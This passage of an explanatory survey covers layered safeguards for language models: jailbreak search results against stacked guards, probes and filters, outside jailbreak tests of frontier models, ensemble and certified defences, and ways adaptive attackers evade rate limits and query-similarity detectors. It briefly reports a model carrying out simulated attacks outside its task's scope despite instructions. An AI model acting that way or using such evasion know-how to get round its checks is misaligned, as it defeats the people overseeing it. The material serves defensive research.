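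The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original wording, and it scored a random one of them above a random harmless request 93% of the time. But it blocked none of the 300 prompts from the search. The early-layer probe was better at telling two harmless collections apart than at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so it had largely learned to recognise topics. Both probes read only the prompt, whereas Anthropic's probes score the answer as the model writes it, so these results may not carry over to Anthropic's design.

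The safeguards ranked differently against the second search. It made a thirtieth as many attempts as the first and, as expected, succeeded far less often against most safeguards, but it got past the guard model 19% of the time. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of attempts against the guard failed, but 78% failed without any safeguard, so the guard lowered the success rate by only three points. This comparison may understate the guard's value, because the searches against a safeguard continued from the prompts found against the unprotected model. The refusal-priming prompt had made no difference to the first search, but it limited the second to a 7% success rate.

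### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

A designer who wants to combine safeguards needs to know how their failures overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that could describe this.

| Quantity | What the evaluator does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | Attacks each safeguard separately and compares which requests got through | Whether an attacker can get the same harmful requests past each safeguard, using different prompts |
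| Shared failure | Runs the same prompts through both safeguards | Whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt |
| Stack success rate | Attacks all the layers together | What gets through the system in use |

Suppose an attacker can get the same 80 of 100 requests past each of two safeguards, A and B, but needs a different wording for each safeguard. If each safeguard blocks every prompt written to evade the other, both are vulnerable to exactly the same requests, but none of these prompts gets past both.

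Separate attacks on safeguards A and B can also have no successful requests in common, even when the two safeguards always fail together. This occurs if every prompt that gets past one also gets past the other, but the search happens to succeed against A on one half of the requests and against B on the other half.

Neither case determines the third quantity. In the first case, an attacker who targets both safeguards at once might find a third wording that passes both for most of the requests, or for none. The layers can also affect one another. For example, a layer that adds an instruction or changes some characters alters the input to later layers.

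The joint-miss formula applies only to the second quantity because it requires a shared input. Yang measured that quantity for rules and judges, but on actions that nobody had adapted to the checkers. Alotaibi and Ahmed say they measured the first quantity in an earlier version of their study but described the safeguards as failing "on the same inputs".

### What two attacks share without any safeguard

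When attacked separately, the safeguards let through mostly the same requests. Across the fifteen pairs that exclude the guard model, the correlation between two safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. An evaluator could easily take this as evidence that the safeguards share a weakness.

Three runs of the search on the unprotected model served as a control. The outcomes of any two runs correlated at 0.62 on average, although there was no safeguard to cause it. At a success rate of 74%, two runs therefore had the same outcome on about 85 of 100 requests, compared with the 62 expected by chance. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, and the search succeeds on those each time.

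Five of the fifteen pairs were above the control value of 0.62, by at most 0.026. The three control comparisons ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, and the 95% interval for a typical pair was 0.34 wide, so no pair clearly exceeded the control. This doesn't mean that the safeguards fail independently, because five of the six safeguards had hardly affected the search, and comparing two of those was almost the same as comparing two runs against no safeguard.

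Most of the correlation came from differences in difficulty between requests, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failures. Once the researchers adjusted for how often each request got through to the unprotected model, the average correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.17.

Pairs that included the guard model had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11, but a low correlation is weak evidence of diversity when failure rates differ widely. The guard model's failure rate was 3% and the likelihood filter's was 72%, which limits their correlation to at most 0.11. That pair reached the maximum, so every request that got past the guard model also got past the filter in the filter's own test.

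The control takes several runs to estimate. On the second protected model, Llama-2-7b-chat, the first two runs correlated at 0.50, and no pair of safeguards had a higher correlation. A third run correlated with the first two at only 0.24 and 0.17, so the control was too uncertain to use.

### Running the same prompts through every safeguard

To measure shared failures, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 prompts through every safeguard. These were the final prompts from eight searches, one against each safeguard and one against the unprotected model. Neither the likelihood filter nor the early-layer probe blocked any prompts, so both passed on the primary model's answers. This gave them a correlation of exactly 1, which would normally mean that they share every weakness.

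They therefore recommend running the prompts on the unprotected model as well. A safeguard whose results correlate almost perfectly with that model's isn't doing anything useful on those prompts. Four of the seven had correlations of 0.94 or higher with the unprotected model. The guard model, which blocked 786 of the 800 prompts, had a correlation of 0.07.

Counting blocked prompts isn't enough to tell whether a safeguard helps. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its results correlated at 0.965 with the unprotected model's because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly statistic blocked 295, but its correlation was 0.52, so more of the prompts it blocked would have worked.

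The 800 prompts also form a transfer matrix. As in Mitra's study, the percentages include prompts that failed against the safeguard they were made for. These are three of its rows for Vicuna:

| Prompts made against | Unprotected model | Likelihood filter | Aggregator | Guard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 68% | 68% | 58% | 2% |
| Aggregator | 74% | 74% | 60% | 1% |
| Guard model | 78% | 78% | 55% | 3% |

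Most of the safeguards gave the search nothing to adapt to. Excluding the guard model, prompts succeeded only two points more often against the safeguard they were made for than against the others. Read with the first column, then, the high rates don't suggest that attacks transfer easily between safeguards.

### Attacking the assembled stack

The assembled stack follows the veto rule. Alotaibi and Ahmed used the separate tests to predict how often attacks on the stack would succeed, counting a request as vulnerable only if it got past every layer in that layer's own test. They then compared the prediction with the actual success rate. Because the guard model provided nearly all the protection, they also tested the other six layers without it, along with four pairs of layers.

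| Layers | Best single layer | Predicted from separate tests | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and aggregator | 65% | 59% | 66% |

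None of the four pairs let through less than its stronger member alone. The six layers together improved on the best single layer by seven points, less than the 17 points predicted from the separate tests. The measured rates correspond to 7 successes in 300 attempts with all seven layers and 9 with the guard model alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The separate tests made the stack look stronger than it was. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between the layers, but luck in the search could also produce much of it. A request counts toward the prediction only if every separate search succeeds on it, whereas an attacker on the assembled stack needs only one search to succeed. Two runs against the unprotected model, with a success rate of 74% each and a correlation of 0.62 between them, both succeed on about 67% of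 requests. Predicting from two such runs would therefore understate the true rate by seven points even with no safeguards. The gaps for the four pairs were between 6.7 and 8.7 points.

Multiplying the success rates would have been far worse, because it counts the primary model's own refusals six times. The six layers' rates multiply to 14%, but six layers that did nothing would give 0.74⁶, or 16%.

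### The cost in harmless requests

The full stack refused 83 of 100 harmless requests. Separate tests of the layers had predicted 60 refusals, because no layer alone refused the other 23. Luck in the search can't explain this gap, because there was no search over harmless requests. Two of the layers, the refusal-priming prompt and the aggregator, change how the primary model answers, and together they probably make it refuse requests that neither would make it refuse alone.

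If the layers had refused requests independently, the separate tests would imply 81 refusals. The figure was 60, so the layers tended to refuse the same requests. This overlap helps users because fewer requests are refused in total, but interactions between the layers cancelled out that advantage.

The guard model alone refused 26 of the harmless requests and let through 3% of attacks from the first search. Adding six more layers more than tripled the number of harmless requests refused but did not measurably improve security.

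The harmless requests were written as counterparts to the harmful ones, so a stack would refuse far fewer harmless requests in ordinary use. But the researchers had set the thresholds on easier text, choosing each one to block 1% of a collection of 805 general instructions. At these thresholds, the middle-layer probe blocked about a quarter of the harmless counterparts. On another collection, designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, the full stack refused 398 of 400 harmless requests.

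### A better-protected model and a noisy grader

Vicuna is easy to attack, so Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, another small model from 2023, which refuses requests much more readily. The first search succeeded in 15% of attempts against the unprotected Llama-2. With all seven layers, it succeeded in none of 300 attempts, but the stack also refused every harmless request. Without the guard model, the other six layers let through 6.3% of attempts, compared with 1.3% predicted from the separate tests and 5.3% for the best single layer.

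On Llama-2, the search succeeded in half of its attempts against the aggregator, compared with 15% against no safeguard. Most of the difference came from the prompts. The researchers took one set of prompts that the search had produced against the aggregator and ran it on the unprotected model, where 42% worked. The 15% baseline therefore understated how vulnerable Llama-2 was. The aggregator may also have made the attacks slightly more likely to work, since 53% of the same prompts worked with it in place, but that difference could be due to chance.

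Automated grading added noise. When the grader judged the same answer twice, its verdicts on whether the attack had succeeded differed in 4.7% of cases. It also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, most of them from successful attacks, so the researchers had a second model judge those. One of the two researchers labelled 618 answers, mostly difficult cases, without seeing the automated verdicts, and judged 494 of them harmful, compared with 402 for the graders. The true success rates may therefore be somewhat higher. These errors are too small to explain the difference between 3% and 74%, but they matter for comparisons between the weaker safeguards. With the human labels, only pairs of safeguards that included the guard model exceeded the control.

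The study covers only single-message attacks and one order of layers. The text filters, which need little compute, come first, and the guard model then checks the prompt before the two layers that change how the primary model answers. Attacks could succeed more or less often if the layers were in a different order.

### Outside tests of frontier models

Today's commercial models are far more capable than Vicuna and have stronger safeguards. Outside testers mostly report whether they found a universal jailbreak, which works across many forbidden requests, and how much effort it took. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs such tests in cooperation with the developers.

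UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two models released six months apart and found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for some kinds of malicious request. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, but every system tested remained vulnerable.

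The effort needed to break a model's safeguards can vary almost as much between topics within one model. Xander Davies said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that his team took about five hours to break a model on a narrow set of biological requests, but about ten minutes on other harmful topics. A single figure for a model's resistance can hide large gaps in what its safeguards cover. Davies attributed the improvement in safeguards to what developers invest in them, for example in separate classifiers, rather than to more capable models.

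OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026 with its "strongest set of safeguards to date", according to the *GPT-5.5 System Card*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

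UK AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing up to its launch in July, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by the security vendor Penligent. Some took only hours to find, though the testers had extensive inside information.

In the same month, the nonprofit FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, the version it tested. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes how the group ran 1,500 attacks, built from more than 60 publicly documented techniques, on each of four models. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

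| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The two results for GPT-5.6 are compatible because FAR.AI tested only combinations of known techniques, while UK AISI's experts could use inside information to look for new ones. FAR.AI describes its test as a minimum standard, which a system can meet without being secure. Automated attacks can also go beyond known techniques. UK AISI announced one in February 2026 that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

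OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, has several layers of safeguards. The model refuses some requests itself, fast classifiers flag suspicious conversations, and a slower reasoning model decides whether to block the answer. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI trains the model's refusals on biological topics separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". Separate training is sensible, but Eckhardt and Lee's model shows why it doesn't guarantee independent errors.

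Four private companies attacked Astra's safeguards before its release and could see which stage had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which included how much forbidden help an attack unlocked and how much it weakened the model's abilities. OpenAI did find new jailbreaks in its own searches that produced help with cyberattacks, and says it has since added protections against them.

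The biosecurity organisation SecureBio measured both kinds of error on a set of biological requests. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that UK AISI also tested Astra, but with the cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out a simulated attack on software outside the scope of its task. The test did not measure how many of these attacks the classifiers would have stopped.

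## Making it harder to pass both classifiers

In Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, six extra safeguards added almost nothing to the guard model's protection. Instead of adding safeguards, a designer can try to make a given pair of classifiers harder to pass, through training, mathematical proof, information that attackers lack, or limits on their attempts.

### Training the checker on joint attacks

The defender can run an adaptive attacker's search during training and teach the checker to recognise inputs that fool both models. Metzen's group did this in 2017 and kept its detector's accuracy above 70%. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, report much better results with a method called RADAR. It leaves the primary model unchanged and retrains only the detector, a full-size image network that reads the picture itself. For each batch of training images, the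 method looks for small changes that raise

J_cls + J_det

To evade both classifiers, an attack tries to increase the errors of the primary model and the detector, as Metzen's attack does. The two goals can conflict, because a change that fools one model may make the other harder to fool. Lapid and colleagues therefore used two attacks from Bryniarski's group. The selective attack works only on the models it has not yet fooled. The orthogonal attack removes the part of each step that would interfere with the other goal.

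They tested six detectors against attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, and allowed a false alarm rate of 5%. Before retraining, the detectors recognised ordinary attacks almost perfectly, but the orthogonal attack got past both models on 84% of CIFAR-10 photographs and 98% of house numbers. After retraining, it succeeded on about 1% of the photographs and practically none of the house numbers. The detectors also worked with primary models that weren't used in their training.

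These results need an independent test. Lapid and colleagues trained the detectors on the orthogonal attack, then tested them on that attack, the closely related selective one, and an ordinary attack that ignores the detector. The joint attack stopped making progress after a few steps, which they took as a sign of robustness, but an attack also stalls when the gradient is useless. The only step size they give, 0.03, is almost half the total change allowed, so smaller steps would be worth trying.

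Tramèr's calculation gives another reason for caution. False alarms of 5%, joint evasion of 1% and ordinary errors of about 7% imply at least 87% accuracy at 16/255. That in turn implies a slow classifier with the same accuracy at 8/255, but the best classifier he knew of in 2021 reached only 79% at 4/255. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also trained their verifier on joint attacks, and it still missed 57% of attacks at 8/255.

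### Why repeated retraining failed on logits

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, started from the detector by Roth's group, which checks how noise affects the primary model's logits. They built a small network that takes as input the ten logits for an image and the average logits for its noisy copies. At a suitable noise level, this network detected practically every image from Carlini and Wagner's attack. They then designed an attack that produces images whose logits match the average logits of ordinary images in the false category, both with and without noise. This attack reduced the detection rate to 1.6%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

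Training the detector on these mimicry images raised the detection rate to 62.7%, but an attack aimed at the new detector cut it to 1.7%. The researchers then alternated between attacking and retraining for 25 rounds. The final detector caught 83.1% of the original mimicry images but only 2.9% of images made to fool it, a lower rate than for ordinary images.

| | RADAR | Logit detector |
|---|---|---|
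| What the detector reads | All 3,072 pixel values | 20 numbers from the primary model |
| Size of the detector | 11 to 50 layers | Two hidden layers of 100 units |
| Retraining | 20 passes over the training images, with new attacks for every batch | 25 rounds, each with 1,000 attacked and 1,000 ordinary images |
| Allowed change per pixel value | 16/255 | 8/255 |
| Joint attacks that succeed on CIFAR-10 | 1% to 2% | 97% |

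The most likely reason for the difference is that the detectors take different inputs. An attacker who can change 3,072 pixel values has plenty of freedom to reproduce 20 numbers, and training can't teach a detector to separate two images that give it the same 20 numbers. A detector that takes the whole image can still look for traces of the attack in the pixels. But the studies also differ in detector size, training data and allowed change, and neither varied these one at a time, so the cause is uncertain. Hosseini and colleagues conclude only that logits can't reveal adversarial examples.

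How well retraining works also depends on which attacks it includes. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) trained detectors of AI-manipulated images on several attacks at once. Leaving out any one of them raised the attackers' success rate in every setting tested. The gains from this training were uneven when the test images came from a different collection than the training images. The main drawback of retraining is computing time, since every update requires a new search for attacks. Retraining only the checker leaves the primary model's accuracy unchanged, but users still get the checker's false alarms.

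### Penalising gradients that point the same way

Another approach is to train two models together so that they have different weaknesses. If they disagree strongly about an input, the system rejects it. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, added a penalty to the usual training of two small digit classifiers:

cos(g₁, g₂)²

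Here g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two models' probabilities for the correct category, and the cosine measures how closely they align. The penalty is zero when the gradients are perpendicular. Training with this penalty reduced the average cosine from 0.21 to 0.002 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The transfer rate of an iterative attack fell from 27–31% to 12–13%, depending on which model the researchers attacked. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, it fell from 4–5% to about 2%.

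The linear formula for two boundaries suggests that opposed gradients should protect even better. The researchers reached an average cosine of −0.91 between the gradients, but the iterative attack transferred 44% to 49% of the time, more often than with no penalty. They suggest that the gradients were not opposed enough, or that a large change may pass through a region where a model's confidence rises and end in another where it falls. The formula describes only small changes, but this attack could change each pixel value by up to 1.0, the full range from black to white.

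These tests all measured transfer, but the paper explains why a joint attack would still work. A step along the average of two perpendicular gradients lowers both models' confidence. The researchers calculate that a one-step attack needs to double its step size, but the distortion grows by only 41%, as in the linear case, because the average is shorter than either gradient.

### Training each model on the other's weaknesses

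Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, argue that perpendicular gradients are a poor measure of different weaknesses. They look instead for the faint patterns that each model relies on. Suppose model j sees a photograph of a dog and one of a truck. The method alters the truck slightly until model j's activations in one layer closely match those for the dog. A person still sees a truck, but model j tends to see a dog. The method then trains model i to label the altered image "truck". With x for the dog, x_s for the truck and y_s for the label "truck", the loss for model i is

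sum over j ≠ i of Jᵢ(x′ⱼ(x, x_s), y_s)

where x′ⱼ is the image altered to mislead model j, and Jᵢ is model i's error. The models take turns, so each learns to resist changes that mislead the others. Ordinary adversarial training would train each model on attacks against itself. DVERGE lets each model keep some weaknesses, provided that the others don't share them, which costs less accuracy on unaltered images.

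When three models were trained on CIFAR-10 with DVERGE, only 3% to 6% of the images that fooled one model also fooled another. Under an earlier method that encourages models to disagree about the wrong categories, the rate was 60% to 70%. But the researchers concede that DVERGE is still weak against an attacker with full access to the models. Each model has weaknesses, and a stronger attack can exploit several of them together.

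Adding adversarial training to the method helped against transferred attacks. But attackers with full access to the models who made large changes to the inputs then succeeded more often than they did against models given adversarial training alone. The researchers explain that the models have limited capacity, so learning varied faint patterns leaves less room for robust ones. Training with the method takes about as long as adversarial training.

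### Adding smoothness to diversity

*TRS* (2021) examines why low gradient similarity isn't enough. The gradients of two models can be perpendicular at almost every point while their boundaries still lie close together. A small change can then cross both, because the gradients change direction along the way. The method therefore penalises similar gradients and large gradients together:

λ_a · |cos(∇J₁, ∇J₂)| + λ_b · max(‖∇J₁‖ + ‖∇J₂‖)

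The maximum covers all points in a small neighbourhood of the training image, and λ_a and λ_b set the weight of each part. Keeping gradients small throughout the neighbourhood makes the models smoother. The first part uses the absolute value because minimising a plain cosine would push the gradients in opposite directions and make the models' outputs conflict.

The paper also proves an upper limit on transfer for attacks that aim at a particular false category. For small enough changes, the probability that one change gives both models that false label is at most

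(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

The numerator is the sum of the models' average errors on ordinary data. In the denominator, ℓ is the smallest error that either model assigns to the false label before the attack, ε is the size of the change, and B limits the length of the gradients. S is the highest cosine between the gradients, and β limits how quickly a gradient changes from point to point. A larger denominator lowers the limit on transfer.

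In the formula, the factor after εB is 2 for parallel gradients and 1.71 for perpendicular ones, so making the gradients perpendicular reduces the whole term by only 15% by itself. Halving B halves the term, and smoother models also have a smaller β.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under one-step attack, up to 0.02 per pixel value | Accuracy under 50-step attack, up to 0.01 | Accuracy under 50-step attack, up to 0.02 |
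|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity penalty alone | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

These attacks had full access to the combined models. The gradient penalty alone looks useful against the one-step attack but fails completely against the longer one. TRS does better, but a change of 0.02, only about five steps on the 8-bit scale, reduces its accuracy to 15.1%. On handwritten digits, TRS kept 93% accuracy under the 50-step attack with changes of up to 0.1, but another kind of attack with no fixed limit per pixel reduced its accuracy to 1.4% at the attack's stronger setting.

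### What later tests found

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) tested models trained with DVERGE and TRS, picking one at random for each input. The paper's attack, designed for this random choice, lowered accuracy much further than a standard attack did. Training had made each model resist images designed to fool the others, but none was robust on its own, so picking among them at random looked secure only when the attack was too weak.

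*CARE* (2024) tested combinations of models on security data and also found little benefit. One attack fooled a single decision tree every time but a combination of trees only 51% of the time. Two other attacks fooled all but one of the tested combinations at least 96% of the time. One of these, HopSkipJump, needs only the system's verdicts, so hiding the scores would not have stopped it. Adversarial training did better in the same study and barely reduced detection of ordinary threats.

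Smoothness can also work against diversity. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that limiting how strongly models respond to small input changes made each one more robust but increased transfer between them. This is consistent with *TRS*, which penalises similar gradients as well as encouraging smoothness. LOTOS, a method from the 2025 thesis, reduced transfer by making the models' layers less alike. Its reported gains were against attackers without full access and random noise. According to the thesis, most earlier diversity methods either take a lot of computation or noticeably reduce accuracy.

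A designer can also choose two models that differ from each other from among those already available. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies sets of models that are about equally accurate on the same task. It proves that for linear models, how well an attack transfers from one model to another depends directly on how similar the two are, and its experiments with small neural networks are consistent with this. Choosing existing models avoids special training, but the experiments used attacks on one model, not on the chosen pair.

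Safety training may make large models less diverse. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) cites evidence from 2024 that alignment, the training that makes a model follow its developer's intentions, can make attacks that work on one model more likely to work on another. A guard model from another company may therefore share weaknesses with the primary model if both companies use similar safety training.

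### Proving that small changes can't get through

Attacks can show that a pair is weak but can't prove that it is secure. A certified classifier comes with a mathematical proof for a stated set of changes. One common method, interval bound propagation, calculates the range that every number in the network could take if each pixel value moved by up to ε. For a single weighted sum, the range is

w · x + b ± ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

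Suppose the weights are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, and ε is 0.1. The weights' magnitudes add up to 1, so the score can move by at most 0.1. If the original score is 0.25, the altered score stays between 0.15 and 0.35, so a checker that blocks positive scores will block every altered version within the limit, whatever search the attacker uses.

In 2021, Fatemeh Sheikholeslami and co-authors applied this method to a classifier with an additional "reject" category. For a given image, the proof must show that no wrong category can score higher than both the correct category and "reject" anywhere in the permitted range. The classifier then labels each altered version correctly or rejects it. This requirement is weaker than labelling every version correctly, so more images can be certified.

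This method greatly reduces accuracy. For changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the researchers could give this guarantee for about 36% of test images, and the error rate on unaltered images was about 56%, compared with 6% to 8% for the ordinary classifiers in the RADAR tests. An attacker may or may not be able to find a change that works on an image without the guarantee.

Accuracy suffers partly because the calculated ranges are wider than the real ones. If two units both output x, which can vary by ±ε, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero. But the method treats the units as if they could vary separately, so it calculates a range of ±2ε. This excess grows from layer to layer, so training has to favour networks whose ranges stay narrow, and these are usually less accurate.

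An adaptive attacker can't defeat a correct robustness proof while staying within its stated limit, but can make a larger change or a different kind of change, such as a rotation. Any useful limit is hard to state for language models because an attacker can rewrite the whole request.

### Using information the attacker doesn't control

All the measures so far are for cases where the attacker chooses all the input to both models. A chat service can also give its checker the account's age, payment record or earlier requests. The attacker can still search for new wordings but can't easily change an existing record.

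Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is hostile, and the 1% of accounts with a suspicious history send 1% of all requests but half of the hostile ones. Then 1 in 200 requests from these accounts is hostile. If A and B form a veto and their errors are independent, about 1 in 9 of the requests they block from these accounts would be hostile, compared with 1 in 400 across all accounts. The operator could therefore justify much stricter thresholds for the suspicious accounts.

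The calculation applies only to attackers who don't adapt. Others would buy or steal accounts with a clean history, so the protection depends on how much those accounts cost and how quickly the operator notices the new tactic. Using account history also has drawbacks, because genuine new customers have no history and the service has to store and analyse more of what its users do.

A defender can also hide a random choice from the attacker. A system with eight places where it can switch a protective component on or off has 2⁸ = 256 arrangements, so an attack that works on only one of them would rarely succeed. Adam and colleagues added randomly switched autoencoders to LeNet in 2018 for this reason, but the defense failed against an adaptive attack. On a simpler model, adapting the attack raised its success rate from 47% to 92%. The researchers expected a network with 25 or more layers to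 have too many arrangements for such an attack, but did not test one. The random arrangements also lowered LeNet's accuracy on unaltered digits from 99.0% to 97.2%.

### Withholding verdicts

Even if attackers know how a pair of classifiers works, the operator can limit what they learn from each attempt. Suppose an attacker can vary two independent features of an input, each with 100 options. Only one option for the first feature passes A, and only one for the second passes B. If the system reveals which classifier blocked the input, the attacker can search for each option separately, in at most 200 tries. If it reveals only that it blocked the input, the attacker may have to test up to 10,000 combinations.

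Hiding which classifier blocked an input slows attackers most when they can pass each classifier through separate changes. If one change affects both, hiding this information may help less. It also makes it harder for legitimate users to understand why the system blocked them.

A system that blocks inputs can't hide its verdict entirely, because the attacker sees whether an answer arrives. A silent monitor, such as the Claude-based one described earlier, can hide its verdict, but the answer has already gone out, so the operator can only respond later, for instance by closing the account. A later response is more useful against an attacker who needs many answers than against one who needs just one.

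### Limiting the number of attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because (1 − p)ⁿ is the probability that every attempt fails.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
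| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

When the errors of A and B are independent, adding B reduces the success rate per attempt from 10% to 1%. This greatly lowers the chance of a breach over 10 attempts but barely changes it over 1,000. To keep that chance below 5% at a success rate of 1%, the operator could allow only five attempts. Such a low limit would be unusable for most services, and an attacker with 20 accounts would still have 100 attempts.

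Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success for 10% of forbidden requests and no chance for the rest. The average success rate is again 1%, but 100 attempts at a randomly chosen request have only about a 10% chance of at least one success, because most requests fail every time. An attacker can do much better than the formula predicts by learning from each failure or by choosing an easier request.

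Closing accounts after blocked attempts limits attackers without a fixed quota. If each blocked attempt leads to a ban with probability d, the chance of succeeding before a ban is

p / (p + (1 − p) · d)

With p at 1% and d at 10%, this is about 9%, so an attacker would need 11 accounts on average. But if the checkers also block 2% of harmless messages, the same policy would ban 86% of harmless users within 1,000 messages. If they block only 0.05%, it would ban about 5% of harmless users. Banning only after human review would reduce wrongful bans but take more work.

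### Recognising a search in progress

An attacker who refines an image step by step sends many nearly identical queries. In 2019, Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed storing a compact description of each user's queries and raising an alarm when too many new queries resemble earlier ones. Blacklight, a later system, compares queries across all accounts, so dividing the queries among several accounts doesn't hide the attack. These detectors examine the whole sequence of queries, so they can catch an attack even if each query looks harmless.

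Detectors that flag similar queries worked well against existing query-based attacks, but attackers can adapt to them too. In 2023, Ryan Feng and colleagues used early queries to find how similar two images could be without being flagged, then kept later queries far enough apart to avoid detection. This raised attack success rates against recent detectors from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets, with a reasonable number of queries. A stricter similarity threshold would force attackers to take larger steps, but it would also flag ordinary users who upload several photographs of the same scene.

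Similarity is harder to define for language. Two versions of a forbidden request may share almost no words, and honest users often rephrase a question when the first answer doesn't help. A system that compares meaning instead of wording could recognise more disguised repetitions, but it would need another model to judge meaning, and an attacker can try to fool that model too.
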